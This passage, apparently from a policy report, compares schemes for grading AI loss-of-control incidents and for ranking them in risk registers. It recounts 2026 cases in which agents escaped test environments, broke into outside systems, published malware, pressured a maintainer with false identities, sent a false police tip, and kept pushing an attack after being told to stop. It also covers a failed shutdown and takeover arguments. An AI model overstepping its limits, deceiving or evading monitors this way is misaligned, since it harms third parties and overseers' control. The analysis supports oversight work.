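People also draw comparisons to nuclear accidents without applying the scale's rules. In November 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton likened that summer's AI security breaches to Three Mile Island and predicted a "Chernobyl-type" event by the end of the following year, according to Libero Quotidiano's *Conti correnti bloccati, "verso una Chernobyl dell'Intelligenza artificiale"*. The comparison is a vivid warning, but treating it as a rating would require evidence of actual damage or a very serious failure of barriers, because the scale rates near misses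 no higher than Level 3.

### Proposals for AI

Nobody appears to have published an INES-style scale for AI events, with numbered levels and a count of the safeguards that remained, though several proposals contain parts of one.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, calls for a "common hazard scale" modelled on the U.S. Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels for laboratories. Government agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, test them against real incidents, and publish them within six months. The scale would grade models rather than events, to decide which safeguards each model needs, but raters could use its levels to choose the right column of an INES-style table.

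*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) draws on nuclear reporting. US nuclear operators must report many events that could precede large-scale harm, even events that came nowhere near causing it. In 2024, for example, one utility notified the regulator that a plant's secondary containment hadn't worked for eight hours. A comparable rule for AI might require a company to report that its monitoring had been down overnight, whether or not any agent had misbehaved.

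The closest published scheme for grading AI events is in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). It uses eight criteria to sort incidents into three groups: those that need international coordination, those that merit an alert, and those that need no international response. Stolen or escaped model weights, help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of developer control call for coordination even if nobody has been hurt. This idea comes from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The scheme also has a criterion for near misses that reveal a weakness other systems may share.

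Of the ten incidents assessed against the criteria, five needed coordination, two merited an alert and three needed no international response. The two that merited an alert were a case of strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent and an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. The exposed database had done limited harm but could have done severe harm if exploited. INES would treat it similarly, but would also distinguish between a database with three more safeguards behind it and one with none.

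Gomez and colleagues treat irreversibility in more detail than INES does. They consider separately whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and return society to its earlier state. They also group incidents that share a cause, so many small events can count as one large one. An AI version of INES could use this rule to rate the 300 copies together.

Raters would need good records to grade incidents this way. The article in Eurasia Review proposes a standard report on near misses, covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment measures and the effects. If the report also listed the safeguards that remained, raters in different countries could check each other's counts of them.

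But a scale for events can't rate a slow decline in human control. Gomez and colleagues found this problem in their own framework, which, like the European and Californian rules, assumes that incidents have a beginning and an end. They suggest following the example of banks, which expect some losses from fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed an agreed limit. If regulators set such limits on indicators of human oversight, raters could rate a breach as an event.

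## How are real incidents of AI agents exceeding their limits graded?

Four groups have graded real AI incidents, but nobody appears to have rated one on a nuclear-style scale. METR grades an agent by how closely people would have had to watch it to stop it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank in London, scores how convincing the evidence of misbehaviour is and, separately, how much harm followed. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) sets a warning level that depends largely on how widespread the behaviour has become. Gomez and colleagues decide whether an incident needs an international response. Several incidents in 2026 would score high on one of these scales and close to zero on another.

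### What each scheme measures

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and it contained 44 in June 2026. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Each score has four tiers. In the lowest, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and in the highest, it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. METR uses similar steps to grade the robustness of rogue deployments.

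In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it did something that could have fooled its user even if the user had looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. The tiers don't measure damage, so an agent that wiped a hospital's records from an unguarded computer could score lower than one that evaded a monitor to fake a test result.

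For CLTR's *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected 3.4 million posts from X that contained screenshots of AI conversations or links to them. One AI model discarded about 95% of the posts as irrelevant. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged duplicates, which left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

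The scheming score mainly measures the strength of the evidence, although severe and strategic behaviour also raises it. A post scores 5 if it clearly shows misaligned or covert behaviour and an innocent explanation is less plausible. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, only one scored 8, and none scored 9. A separate harm score depends largely on how much work it took to put things right:

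- 0: no adverse consequences;
- 1: an unwanted result that nobody needed to correct;
- 2: routine correction;
- 3: non-routine work, such as calling in specialists;
- 4: severe or disruptive consequences with significant harm;
- 5: widespread, severe and persistent harm to large populations;
- 6: global harm that nobody can reverse.

CLTR's instructions to the model define all seven levels, but the answer format allows only five, leaving out "very low" and "catastrophic". A model that followed the format would have to record a global catastrophe as "very high".

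In the incident with the highest scheming score, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer who rejected it. Other incidents did more damage but were weaker evidence of scheming. One agent deleted a system holding two and a half years of student work, another caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, and a third sent a stranger about $270,000 in cryptocurrency. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that poor understanding of instructions could explain all three.

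IST's warning levels are closer to an epidemic alert than to a diagnosis. Above Level 0, at which nobody has seen any sign of loss of control, IST defines five more:

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Signs of loss of control, but only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across different deployments |
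| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Corrective measures that no longer work, and harm at scale |

The same event could therefore be part of a Level 2 warning in one year and a Level 3 warning in the next, depending on what else had happened.

Gomez and colleagues apply their eight criteria in order. They first ask whether AI was a cause and whether an existing exclusion applies, such as military use. They then check for events that need immediate international coordination, including loss of developer control. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that these cases leave little time to intervene and that no single organisation can see the whole path to harm.

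If none of these events has occurred, assessors look for related incidents, grade the harm on a five-level scale, and ask whether it crosses borders or is irreversible. Severe harm, at Level 4 or above, leads to coordination if several countries are needed to contain it. A near miss can still merit an alert. The scale has a gap because assessors can't combine scores from different categories. A wave of sexual deepfakes scored 3 in several categories but never reached 4, although regulators treated it as severe.

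### What the agents reached

In July, some of OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test run by the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), they reached Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face's timeline records about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the compromise of the production systems to 11–13 July, roughly two and a half days, so Hugging Face's count presumably includes activity before and after the compromise.

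Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI-based defences, contained it, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity inside its own systems until 19 July. Christiano and Wiblin add that the agents had taken over the computer cluster running their test. The economic damage was small, as Amodei later accepted. But according to IST, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had already worked together to plan the attack in early May, which would mean the incident began about ten weeks before Hugging Face announced it.

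Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six, from three incidents, in which Claude models had gained access to the production systems of three outside organisations. The earliest took place in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. An outside partner had run the tests, and a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet even though they had been told in their instructions that they weren't. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on fifteen computers whose owners had no connection with the test.

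In July tests at the UK's AISI, agents with internet access and fewer safeguards than usual took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Eurasia Review counts 19 such actions, while IST counts 17, 15 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI ended the runs, isolated the machines and found no resulting harm.

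A later review makes that case look worse. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic said on 23 October that it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". The model persisted even after the company told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Anthropic said its newer models were less likely to do this.

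Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June, which the prime minister revealed on 23 September. *Profitable Panic*, a sceptical blog post, adds that the agent opened non-public files and that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government. OpenAI also disclosed incidents involving American federal agencies. In a separate incident on 20 September, an automatic shutdown failed and a model kept running for more than two hours before engineers stopped it manually.

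On 9 October Anthropic described unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. According to Eurasia Review, models worked around restrictions to reach protected data, several cases arose in ordinary use, and Anthropic considered the impact minimal. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator.

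TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* accuses Anthropic of hiding the tip from the police for more than two months. But according to *Profitable Panic*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. If those dates are right, most of the delay was a failure to detect the incident. Better monitoring is needed to shorten that part of the delay, and faster reporting to shorten the nine days after discovery.

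Some agents failed or stopped before finishing. Transluce, a research lab, found signs that AI agents had made rudimentary, apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June, though it couldn't confidently link them to OpenAI. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but the agent never ran them.

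### The incidents on four scales

The table compares seven cases. The three ratings marked "published" come from IST. The rest are the author's estimates, based on each scheme's rules and the facts above. The METR column gives overreach first and deception second, and "middle" covers the two tiers between the lowest and the highest.

| Case | *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | Shaffer Shane and colleagues: harm, 0–6 | Institute for Security and Technology: level, 0–5 | Gomez and colleagues |
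|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Middle; unclear | 3 or 4 | 2 (published) | Coordination |
| Anthropic's three breached organisations | Lowest, or not eligible; lowest | 3 | 2 (published) | Alert |
| AISI's test runs | Middle; middle | 0 or 1 | 2 (published) | Alert |
| Medicare portal | Middle; unclear | 2 or 3 | 3, with the earlier cases | Alert |
| Failed automatic shutdown | Unclear; unclear | 0 or 1 | Unclear | Alert or coordination |
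| False tip to Philadelphia police | Lowest; lowest | 0 or 1 | 3, with the earlier cases | No response |
| Email scripts that never ran | Lowest; unclear | 0 | 1 on its own | No response |

The gap between harm and concern is widest in AISI's test runs. They caused almost no harm, yet IST considered the attempt to plant malicious code the most worrying case of the summer because the agent combined technical skill with an effort to manipulate a person. The harm score doesn't measure that combination. CLTR also gives no points for work done in response to the behaviour rather than the harm, such as an hour spent isolating machines.

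The breaches of the three organisations are hard to place on METR's scale because METR defines overreach by how far an agent *knowingly* exceeded its task, and Claude had concluded that its targets were part of a simulation. The case might not qualify for the catalogue, even though software ran on fifteen strangers' computers.

Gomez and colleagues' outcome for Hugging Face depends on whether the agents' takeover of OpenAI's cluster was a loss of developer control. It probably was, since OpenAI didn't notice for days. If it wasn't, the case would drop to an alert unless the harm was severe. Measured in dollars, the harm in all seven cases appears to fall far below $1.4 billion, the upper limit for a Deviation in *The Loss of Control Playbook*.

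The four scales grade agents that exceed their limits, so a dangerous error by an AI system doing its assigned job can count for little on any of them. According to TRT Haber, CNN reported in September that an American military AI system had produced a false report of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese ship. Military aircraft took off before officials noticed the mistake. METR lists only deliberate acts, CLTR tells its model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, and Gomez and colleagues discarded their military test case as outside the framework's scope. The incident also doesn't clearly match any of IST's seven signs.

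### Was Level 2 too low?

IST rated the summer's incidents at Level 2 because the agents had moved from test environments to real systems and because the cases all showed the same sign, unauthorised acquisition of resources. These reasons rule out Level 1 fairly convincingly, since a test that reaches another company's database is no longer purely a test.

They don't show why the rating shouldn't be higher. Level 3 requires multiple incidents in real use with a consistent pattern across different deployments. IST itself found that in every incident somebody had disabled some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was a route to the internet. That looks like a consistent pattern. IST could reply that the incidents all happened during evaluations, not in ordinary use, but its own argument for Level 2 treats them as having occurred in deployment.

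The British incident could arguably even be graded Level 4. IST identified deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources in it, and three signs in a single case is one of the features of Level 4. The published definition lists several such features, but it is unclear whether an incident needs one or all of them. If one is enough, AISI's tests reached Level 4 even though they did no known harm.

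In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the scheme's designers, Ritika Verma says Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether people can still reverse the situation. At Level 3 they can intervene and correct the course, while at Level 4 that ability may be starting to break down. People ended all of the summer's incidents, which supports a rating below 4. Level 3 fits best, particularly after the disclosures of September and October. IST published its rating on 6 August, before most of that information was public.

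The wider dispute is about what the incidents could have become. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and cited the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He says the main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

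*Profitable Panic* argues that each incident looked minor on its own, since a spam filter stopped the police tip and OpenAI's products kept running. It also complains that nobody reports how often AI systems work without trouble. That is a fair complaint about the news coverage, and Anthropic's review partly addresses it by reporting six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Those runs were evaluations, not ordinary use, so the rate may not apply elsewhere. If it did, a company with a million runs a day would have about 43 such cases daily.

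Gomez and colleagues would instead assess incidents that share a cause as a group. The summer's incidents are a good candidate for grouping because IST identified three conditions they shared. Christiano's comparison still assumes that future agents will have the ambitions these ones lacked, and grouping the incidents doesn't support that assumption. IST found that the agents were focused on finishing their tasks, or appearing to finish them, and showed no broader aim.

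### Can an AI model do the grading?

With 183,420 posts to read, CLTR had little choice but to use an AI model. The researchers tested nine models on 52 posts that two human experts had also scored. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the number of posts that received score $i$ from one rater and $j$ from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the difference is squared, a disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one.

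The two humans had an agreement score of 0.70 with each other, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their consensus. This doesn't quite show that the model is a better judge than a person, because a consensus of two people is less erratic than either person alone and so is easier to agree with. The researchers also chose the best of nine models using the same 52 posts, which tends to inflate the winner's score. And the human experts used only the scheming rubric, so the test doesn't measure how well the model scores harm.

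A larger problem is that genuine incidents are rare. Fewer than one in 200 of the posts that Opus 4.6 read scored 5 or more. If it wrongly gave such a score to one post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 qualifying posts would be false positives, or one in five. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. The researchers told the model to choose the lower score when in doubt, which should help, and they read the highest-scoring incidents themselves.

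METR gives its AI grader, Claude Opus 4.7, the smaller job of ranking incidents within each tier. The model judges overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. But seven of the 44 incidents come from Anthropic's published account of Opus 4.7, so the model was probably grading its own conduct in those cases. Having another company's model grade those seven would be an easy check.

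Automatic labeling can also record news about incidents as an incident. The OECD's monitor filed an article about CLTR's July figures as an incident, under the heading *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). A count of the monitor's entries would include the article as one event, though it covers more than 300, some of which might already have their own entries.

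### What the counts leave out

CLTR's monthly count rose from 65 incidents in the first month of its study to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. The number of posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of only 1.7, so more talk about AI misbehaviour doesn't fully explain the increase. But companies released several new, more capable agents during those months, and more people began using them. Without knowing how many AI sessions took place, nobody can tell whether agents misbehaved in a larger share of sessions or were just used more.

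CLTR continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by late August. In one, an agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to get its user into a class. The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June.

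July may not have been a record month for AI loss-of-control incidents, though several reports, including The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), presented it as one. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives the July figure as 306, or 9.9 a day. The last month in CLTR's earlier study, a 32-day period ending on 12 March, had 319 incidents, or 10.0 a day. If the method stayed the same, July's increase returned the rate to its late-winter level after a much lower rate in June.

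The Observatory's count includes an incident only if a user notices it, recognises that it matters and posts evidence on X. Most of these users are software developers. A hospital employee bound by confidentiality probably won't post a screenshot, and users can't report a deception they didn't notice. The count also excludes experiments, so it would omit the break-in at Hugging Face and AISI's test runs. The total could therefore double even if it included none of the year's most serious cases.

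Other collections have different gaps. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news stories. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that it added 148 incidents of every kind between May and July, about half as many as the Observatory found in July alone. METR's catalogue depends on what companies disclose. Of its 44 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's published model reports and three from an OpenAI blog post, a difference that may reflect Anthropic's openness more than its models' behavior. METR also included only the most interesting of more than 100 successful cheating attempts in its own tests.

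Disclosure also affects IST's levels, since they depend on how many incidents people know about. In August, IST asked whether it was a coincidence that all the cases involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of September, Google and Meta had also confirmed containment failures, so the pattern was partly due to other companies not having reported theirs yet. Fladgate, citing Axios, says OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. The public collections contain a small and unrepresentative share of what companies have seen.

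On 10 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report runaway agents to federal authorities immediately or face consequences. If companies comply, the number of known incidents will rise even if agents behave no worse than before, and so will scores on a scale based on how widespread incidents are.

### Does a misconfigured test count?

Anthropic described its three breaches as a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. Claude was instructed to find a way into its targets and told that the environment was simulated, with no limits set on what it could access. On this view, Claude did as it was told and the failure was human, as when soldiers in a training exercise fire live ammunition that an officer issued by accident.

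The comparison is good but incomplete, because Claude had some evidence that its actions would have real effects. In one run, it reasoned that the same action on the real internet would be an actual attack and was "not okay", but then decided that the environment was staged and went ahead. A cautious agent would have stopped to check. The incident is therefore strong evidence of poor containment and weaker evidence of misalignment.

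In October, three American agencies defined a "control incident". According to Eurasia Review, the term means a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. The British case fits, because AISI had permitted internet access but not an attack on a real project. The Hugging Face case fits too, because the agents had no legitimate reason to leave their test environment. It is doubtful that Anthropic's breaches fit, because its partner had directed Claude to break into systems but had connected it to the wrong ones.

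People can lose control of an agent even if it hasn't misbehaved. For up to three months, nobody at Anthropic knew that its models had entered other organisations' systems, so nobody could have intervened. On a plain reading, that meets the Code's broad definition of loss of control, whatever Claude believed. It doesn't meet the Safety Report's definition, because ending a run was neither impossible nor extremely costly once somebody knew about it. The owners of the fifteen computers suffered the same intrusion whatever its cause, so the misconfiguration should be recorded as a cause but shouldn't lower the harm score.

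The failed shutdown of 20 September is closer to a literal loss of control than any of the break-ins. The automatic mechanism for stopping the model didn't work, and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers intervened. If the mechanism was faulty, the model may have done nothing wrong. Three of the four schemes focus on what an agent did or what damage followed, so they could miss such a failure entirely. Only Gomez and colleagues treat a developer's loss of control as serious in its own right, and they would still have to decide whether two hours is long enough to count.

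## How can loss of control and misuse be compared in one risk register?

A failed shutdown may be a serious loss of control, but a government with a limited budget also has to know how likely another one is and whether the money would do more good against hackers or terrorists. Many governments and companies make such decisions with a risk register, a single list in which analysts score risks for likelihood and impact in order to rank them.

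Analysts could compare loss of control and misuse in one risk register by measuring the harm from both in money or deaths, estimating how likely each is to exceed the same damage threshold, scoring several kinds of harm without adding up the scores, or giving the most extreme outcomes their own category.

### How Britain scores its risks

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It covers 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. They then score the scenario's likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5.

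| Score | Likelihood: chance of happening at least once | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The impact bands come from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025*, which gives deaths and costs only as examples. Officials consider seven dimensions of impact: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations.

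For floods and accidents, officials estimate likelihood from data and modelling. For terrorism and other malicious risks, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of the targets. The second method would be a fairly good fit for an AI system that works against its overseers, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists similar conditions for loss of control: propensity, capability and opportunity.

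But the choice of method also affects the score, because officials assess malicious risks over two years and all others over five. If the risk is constant, an event with a 3% chance of happening in two years has about a 7% chance in five. It would score 3 for likelihood as a malicious risk and 4 as an accident. Officials would have to decide whether a scheming AI system counts as a malicious risk before they could score it.

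Scores can change greatly between editions, even for familiar risks. The 2025 register put the loss of drinking water in the lowest band for impact, but the 2026 edition put it in the highest, after further analysis found much larger effects on essential services. On the economic scale, the lowest band means millions of pounds and the highest means tens of billions. If a score can be this far off for water systems, which engineers have run for well over a century, a first score for loss of control could easily be just as far off.

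### AI as a chronic risk

The British government classes AI as a chronic risk, like climate change and antimicrobial resistance, rather than scoring AI itself on this scale. Chronic risks are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. According to the 2025 register, officials assess them separately because the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for them.

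That separate assessment produced the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, whose AI entry covers misuse, biased outputs, job losses and an arms race between countries. The entry links AI to cyberattacks and biological weapons but doesn't mention loss of control. In February 2026, a minister answering a question in Parliament said that a different register, at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does include loss-of-control scenarios, but he gave no scores for them (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

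In his annual threat update in October 2025, the head of MI5 included autonomous AI systems that might evade human control, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. The briefing describes both the likelihood and the impact of loss of control as uncertain.

Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for a slow decline in human control, which has no start date and calls for policy changes more than an emergency response, but less sense for a system that breaks into hospital networks over a weekend. The government defines acute risks as discrete, time-bound events that need a sudden emergency response, which fits the break-in at Hugging Face. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience made a similar complaint about the 2023 register, which left AI out of the acute risks although AI could worsen accidents and cyberattacks.

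### A harm scale without loss of control

The scale behind MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has the opposite gap, because it covers AI but has no category for loss of control. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) lists ten kinds of harm: physical harm; damage to infrastructure, property and the environment; financial loss; toxic content; unequal treatment; and harm to rights, democratic norms and privacy. MIT grades each from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

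Adding loss of control as another category wouldn't be enough to compare it with the others. Mylius explicitly doesn't claim that equal scores in different categories are equally bad, so a 4 for privacy doesn't necessarily matter as much as a 4 for physical harm. The scores, which an AI model assigns, are also rough. Spot checks suggested that for about a fifth of incidents, they may differ from a human's rating by one or two points.

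Experts can find it hard to rate a harm when the scale has no column for it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, including harm to AI systems themselves, on a scale that draws on Mylius's work. The scale covered only harm to people and their surroundings, so the researchers told the experts to adapt its human rights column for harm to AI systems. Several experts said their answers reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk, and the researchers left the ratings for this risk out of their main results. Experts would probably have the same trouble rating a loss of control that hurts nobody.

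### Converting everything to money

Converting every harm to money would put loss of control and misuse in the same unit, but it requires putting a price on a life. Most scales imply one, whether or not their designers intended it. The top band of the British scale starts just above 1,000 deaths or at £10 billion, which works out at £10 million per death. Saeri and colleagues define catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is $100,000 per death. California's threshold for catastrophic risk implies $20 million per person killed or seriously injured.

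Suppose a pandemic that kills a million people is as likely as a cyberattack that costs $500 billion. If each life is valued at $100,000, the deaths amount to $100 billion and the pandemic ranks below the cyberattack, but at $10 million per life they amount to $10 trillion and it ranks far above. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level of their scale may not be equivalent.

Loss of control has a further problem, because most of its expected cost may come from a case that hardly ever happens. Imagine that a loss of control is certain to happen next year, and so is a cyberattack that costs exactly $1 billion. The loss of control has a 90% chance of costing $1 million, a 9.9% chance of costing $1 billion and a 0.1% chance of costing $1 trillion. In millions of dollars, its expected cost is

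$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.099 \times 1{,}000 + 0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 1{,}100,$$

or $1.1 billion, so it ranks just above the cyberattack. About nine-tenths of that figure comes from the trillion-dollar case.

If the chance of the trillion-dollar case drops to 0.01% and the difference moves to the middle case, the expected cost falls to about $200 million, and the cyberattack ranks first by a factor of five. The two risks have equal expected costs when the chance of the worst case is about 0.09%, so the cyberattack ranks first only if the chance is lower than that.

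Experience won't soon show how likely a loss of control is to become a trillion-dollar case. After 100 similar losses of control, the chance of having seen no such case would be 90% if its probability were 0.1%, and 99% if it were 0.01%. Seeing none would therefore hardly favour either estimate.

Conversion is still useful because it shows which number the ranking depends on. A register that listed only "$1.1 billion" would hide this dependence, so it should also list the $1 million cost of a typical event and how much the total changes with the probability of the worst case.

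### What a risk matrix hides

The British government plots its scores on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact. The invented loss of control could go in any of three places on it, depending on which case officials choose as the scenario. The table treats one dollar as one pound for simplicity. It also shows the product of the two scores, which many organisations use to rank risks.

| Case | Likelihood score | Impact score | Product | Share of expected cost |
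|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5 | 1 | 5 | Under 0.1% |
| $1 billion | 4 | 4 | 16 | 9% |
| $1 trillion | 1 | 5 | 5 | 91% |

Multiplying the scores gives the trillion-dollar case the same rank as the million-dollar one, although the trillion-dollar case contributes over 1,000 times as much to the expected cost. The scores are roughly logarithms, so they should be added, because multiplying two quantities means adding their logarithms. The trillion-dollar case also gets the same impact score as a £10 billion loss, because the top band has no upper limit.

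In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such problems are common. Very different risks can share a cell. On the British scale, a 5% chance of losing £10 billion and a 25% chance of losing £90 billion both score 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, but the second has 45 times the expected loss. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can reliably compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten.

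A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. A 6% chance of losing £1.1 billion scores 4 on both scales and has an expected cost of £66 million. A 4% chance of losing £9 billion has the same impact score and a lower likelihood score, but its expected cost is £360 million. Cox found that when severe risks tend to be rare and mild ones common, a matrix can do worse than ranking at random. AI incidents so far look mild and common, while the scenarios that most worry experts are severe and may be rare.

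He also pointed out that a risk's position on the grid isn't enough to decide where to spend money. Officials also need to know how much each measure would reduce a risk and what it would cost. If $10 million would halve the chance of a moderate cyberattack but hardly affect the chance of a terrible loss of control, it might be better to spend the money on preventing the cyberattack, even though that risk ranks lower.

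The British government could reply that it uses the matrix mainly to prepare for emergencies. It plans for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. A hospital without electricity needs generators whether a criminal gang or an AI system cut it off. This is a good defence of the matrix for emergency planning, but it doesn't extend to prevention, because catching the gang and controlling the AI system require different measures.

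### How likely is each to pass the same threshold?

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the results, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was by 2030. This let the researchers avoid choosing a single scenario for each risk. The table shows the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm for four of the risks, both if companies and governments carry on as they are and if they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

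| Risk | Carrying on as now | With cost-effective efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

Of the 24 risks, misalignment was the closest to loss of control, though it is a cause of it. The experts gave misalignment a slightly lower chance of catastrophe than deliberate misuse for weapons and cyberattacks. The 95% interval for misuse, about 15% to 27%, includes the figure for misalignment, so the order of the two is uncertain.

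The study shows that people can at least answer the same question about both kinds of risk. But the experts rated only the risks they knew about, so different people rated different risks. If researchers choose to study misalignment because it worries them, their estimates may be higher than other experts' would have been. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the whole list, the order changed, and overreliance on AI, which ranked only 20th for severity, came eighth.

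Estimates based on a shared threshold also depend heavily on where researchers set it. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as, for example, 800 million deaths. Those forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. Some of the gap between the two groups' estimates probably reflects disagreement, but the thresholds also contribute, because a disaster that kills at least a million people is more likely than one that kills at least 800 million. A threshold also ignores differences in severity above it, so a disaster with 1.1 million deaths gets the same label as extinction.

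### Modelling the steps

Other researchers have built models that break a risk into steps and estimate each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in 2025 by a team led by the French nonprofit SaferAI, models nine cyberattacks, each divided into the stages an attacker has to complete. Human experts and AI models simulating experts estimated how an AI system with given test scores would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The team then combined these estimates thousands of times, drawing values at random each time, to show the range of possible results.

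The core of such a model is a multiplication. Suppose 100 groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $100 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups to 120 and the success rate to 3%, the total rises to $180 million, so AI adds $80 million a year. Analysts can check the starting figures against records of past attacks.

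Loss of control has nothing as detailed. Its best-known model is Carlsmith's six-step argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which gives a probability for each step if the earlier ones have occurred. By 2070, he thought, there was a 65% chance that people could build advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically. There was then an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them, and a 40% chance that making them safe would be much harder than making dangerous ones that still looked attractive to deploy. The fourth step, in which misaligned systems do more than $1 trillion of damage, got 65%. The chance of reaching that point is

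$$0.65 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.65 \approx 0.135,$$

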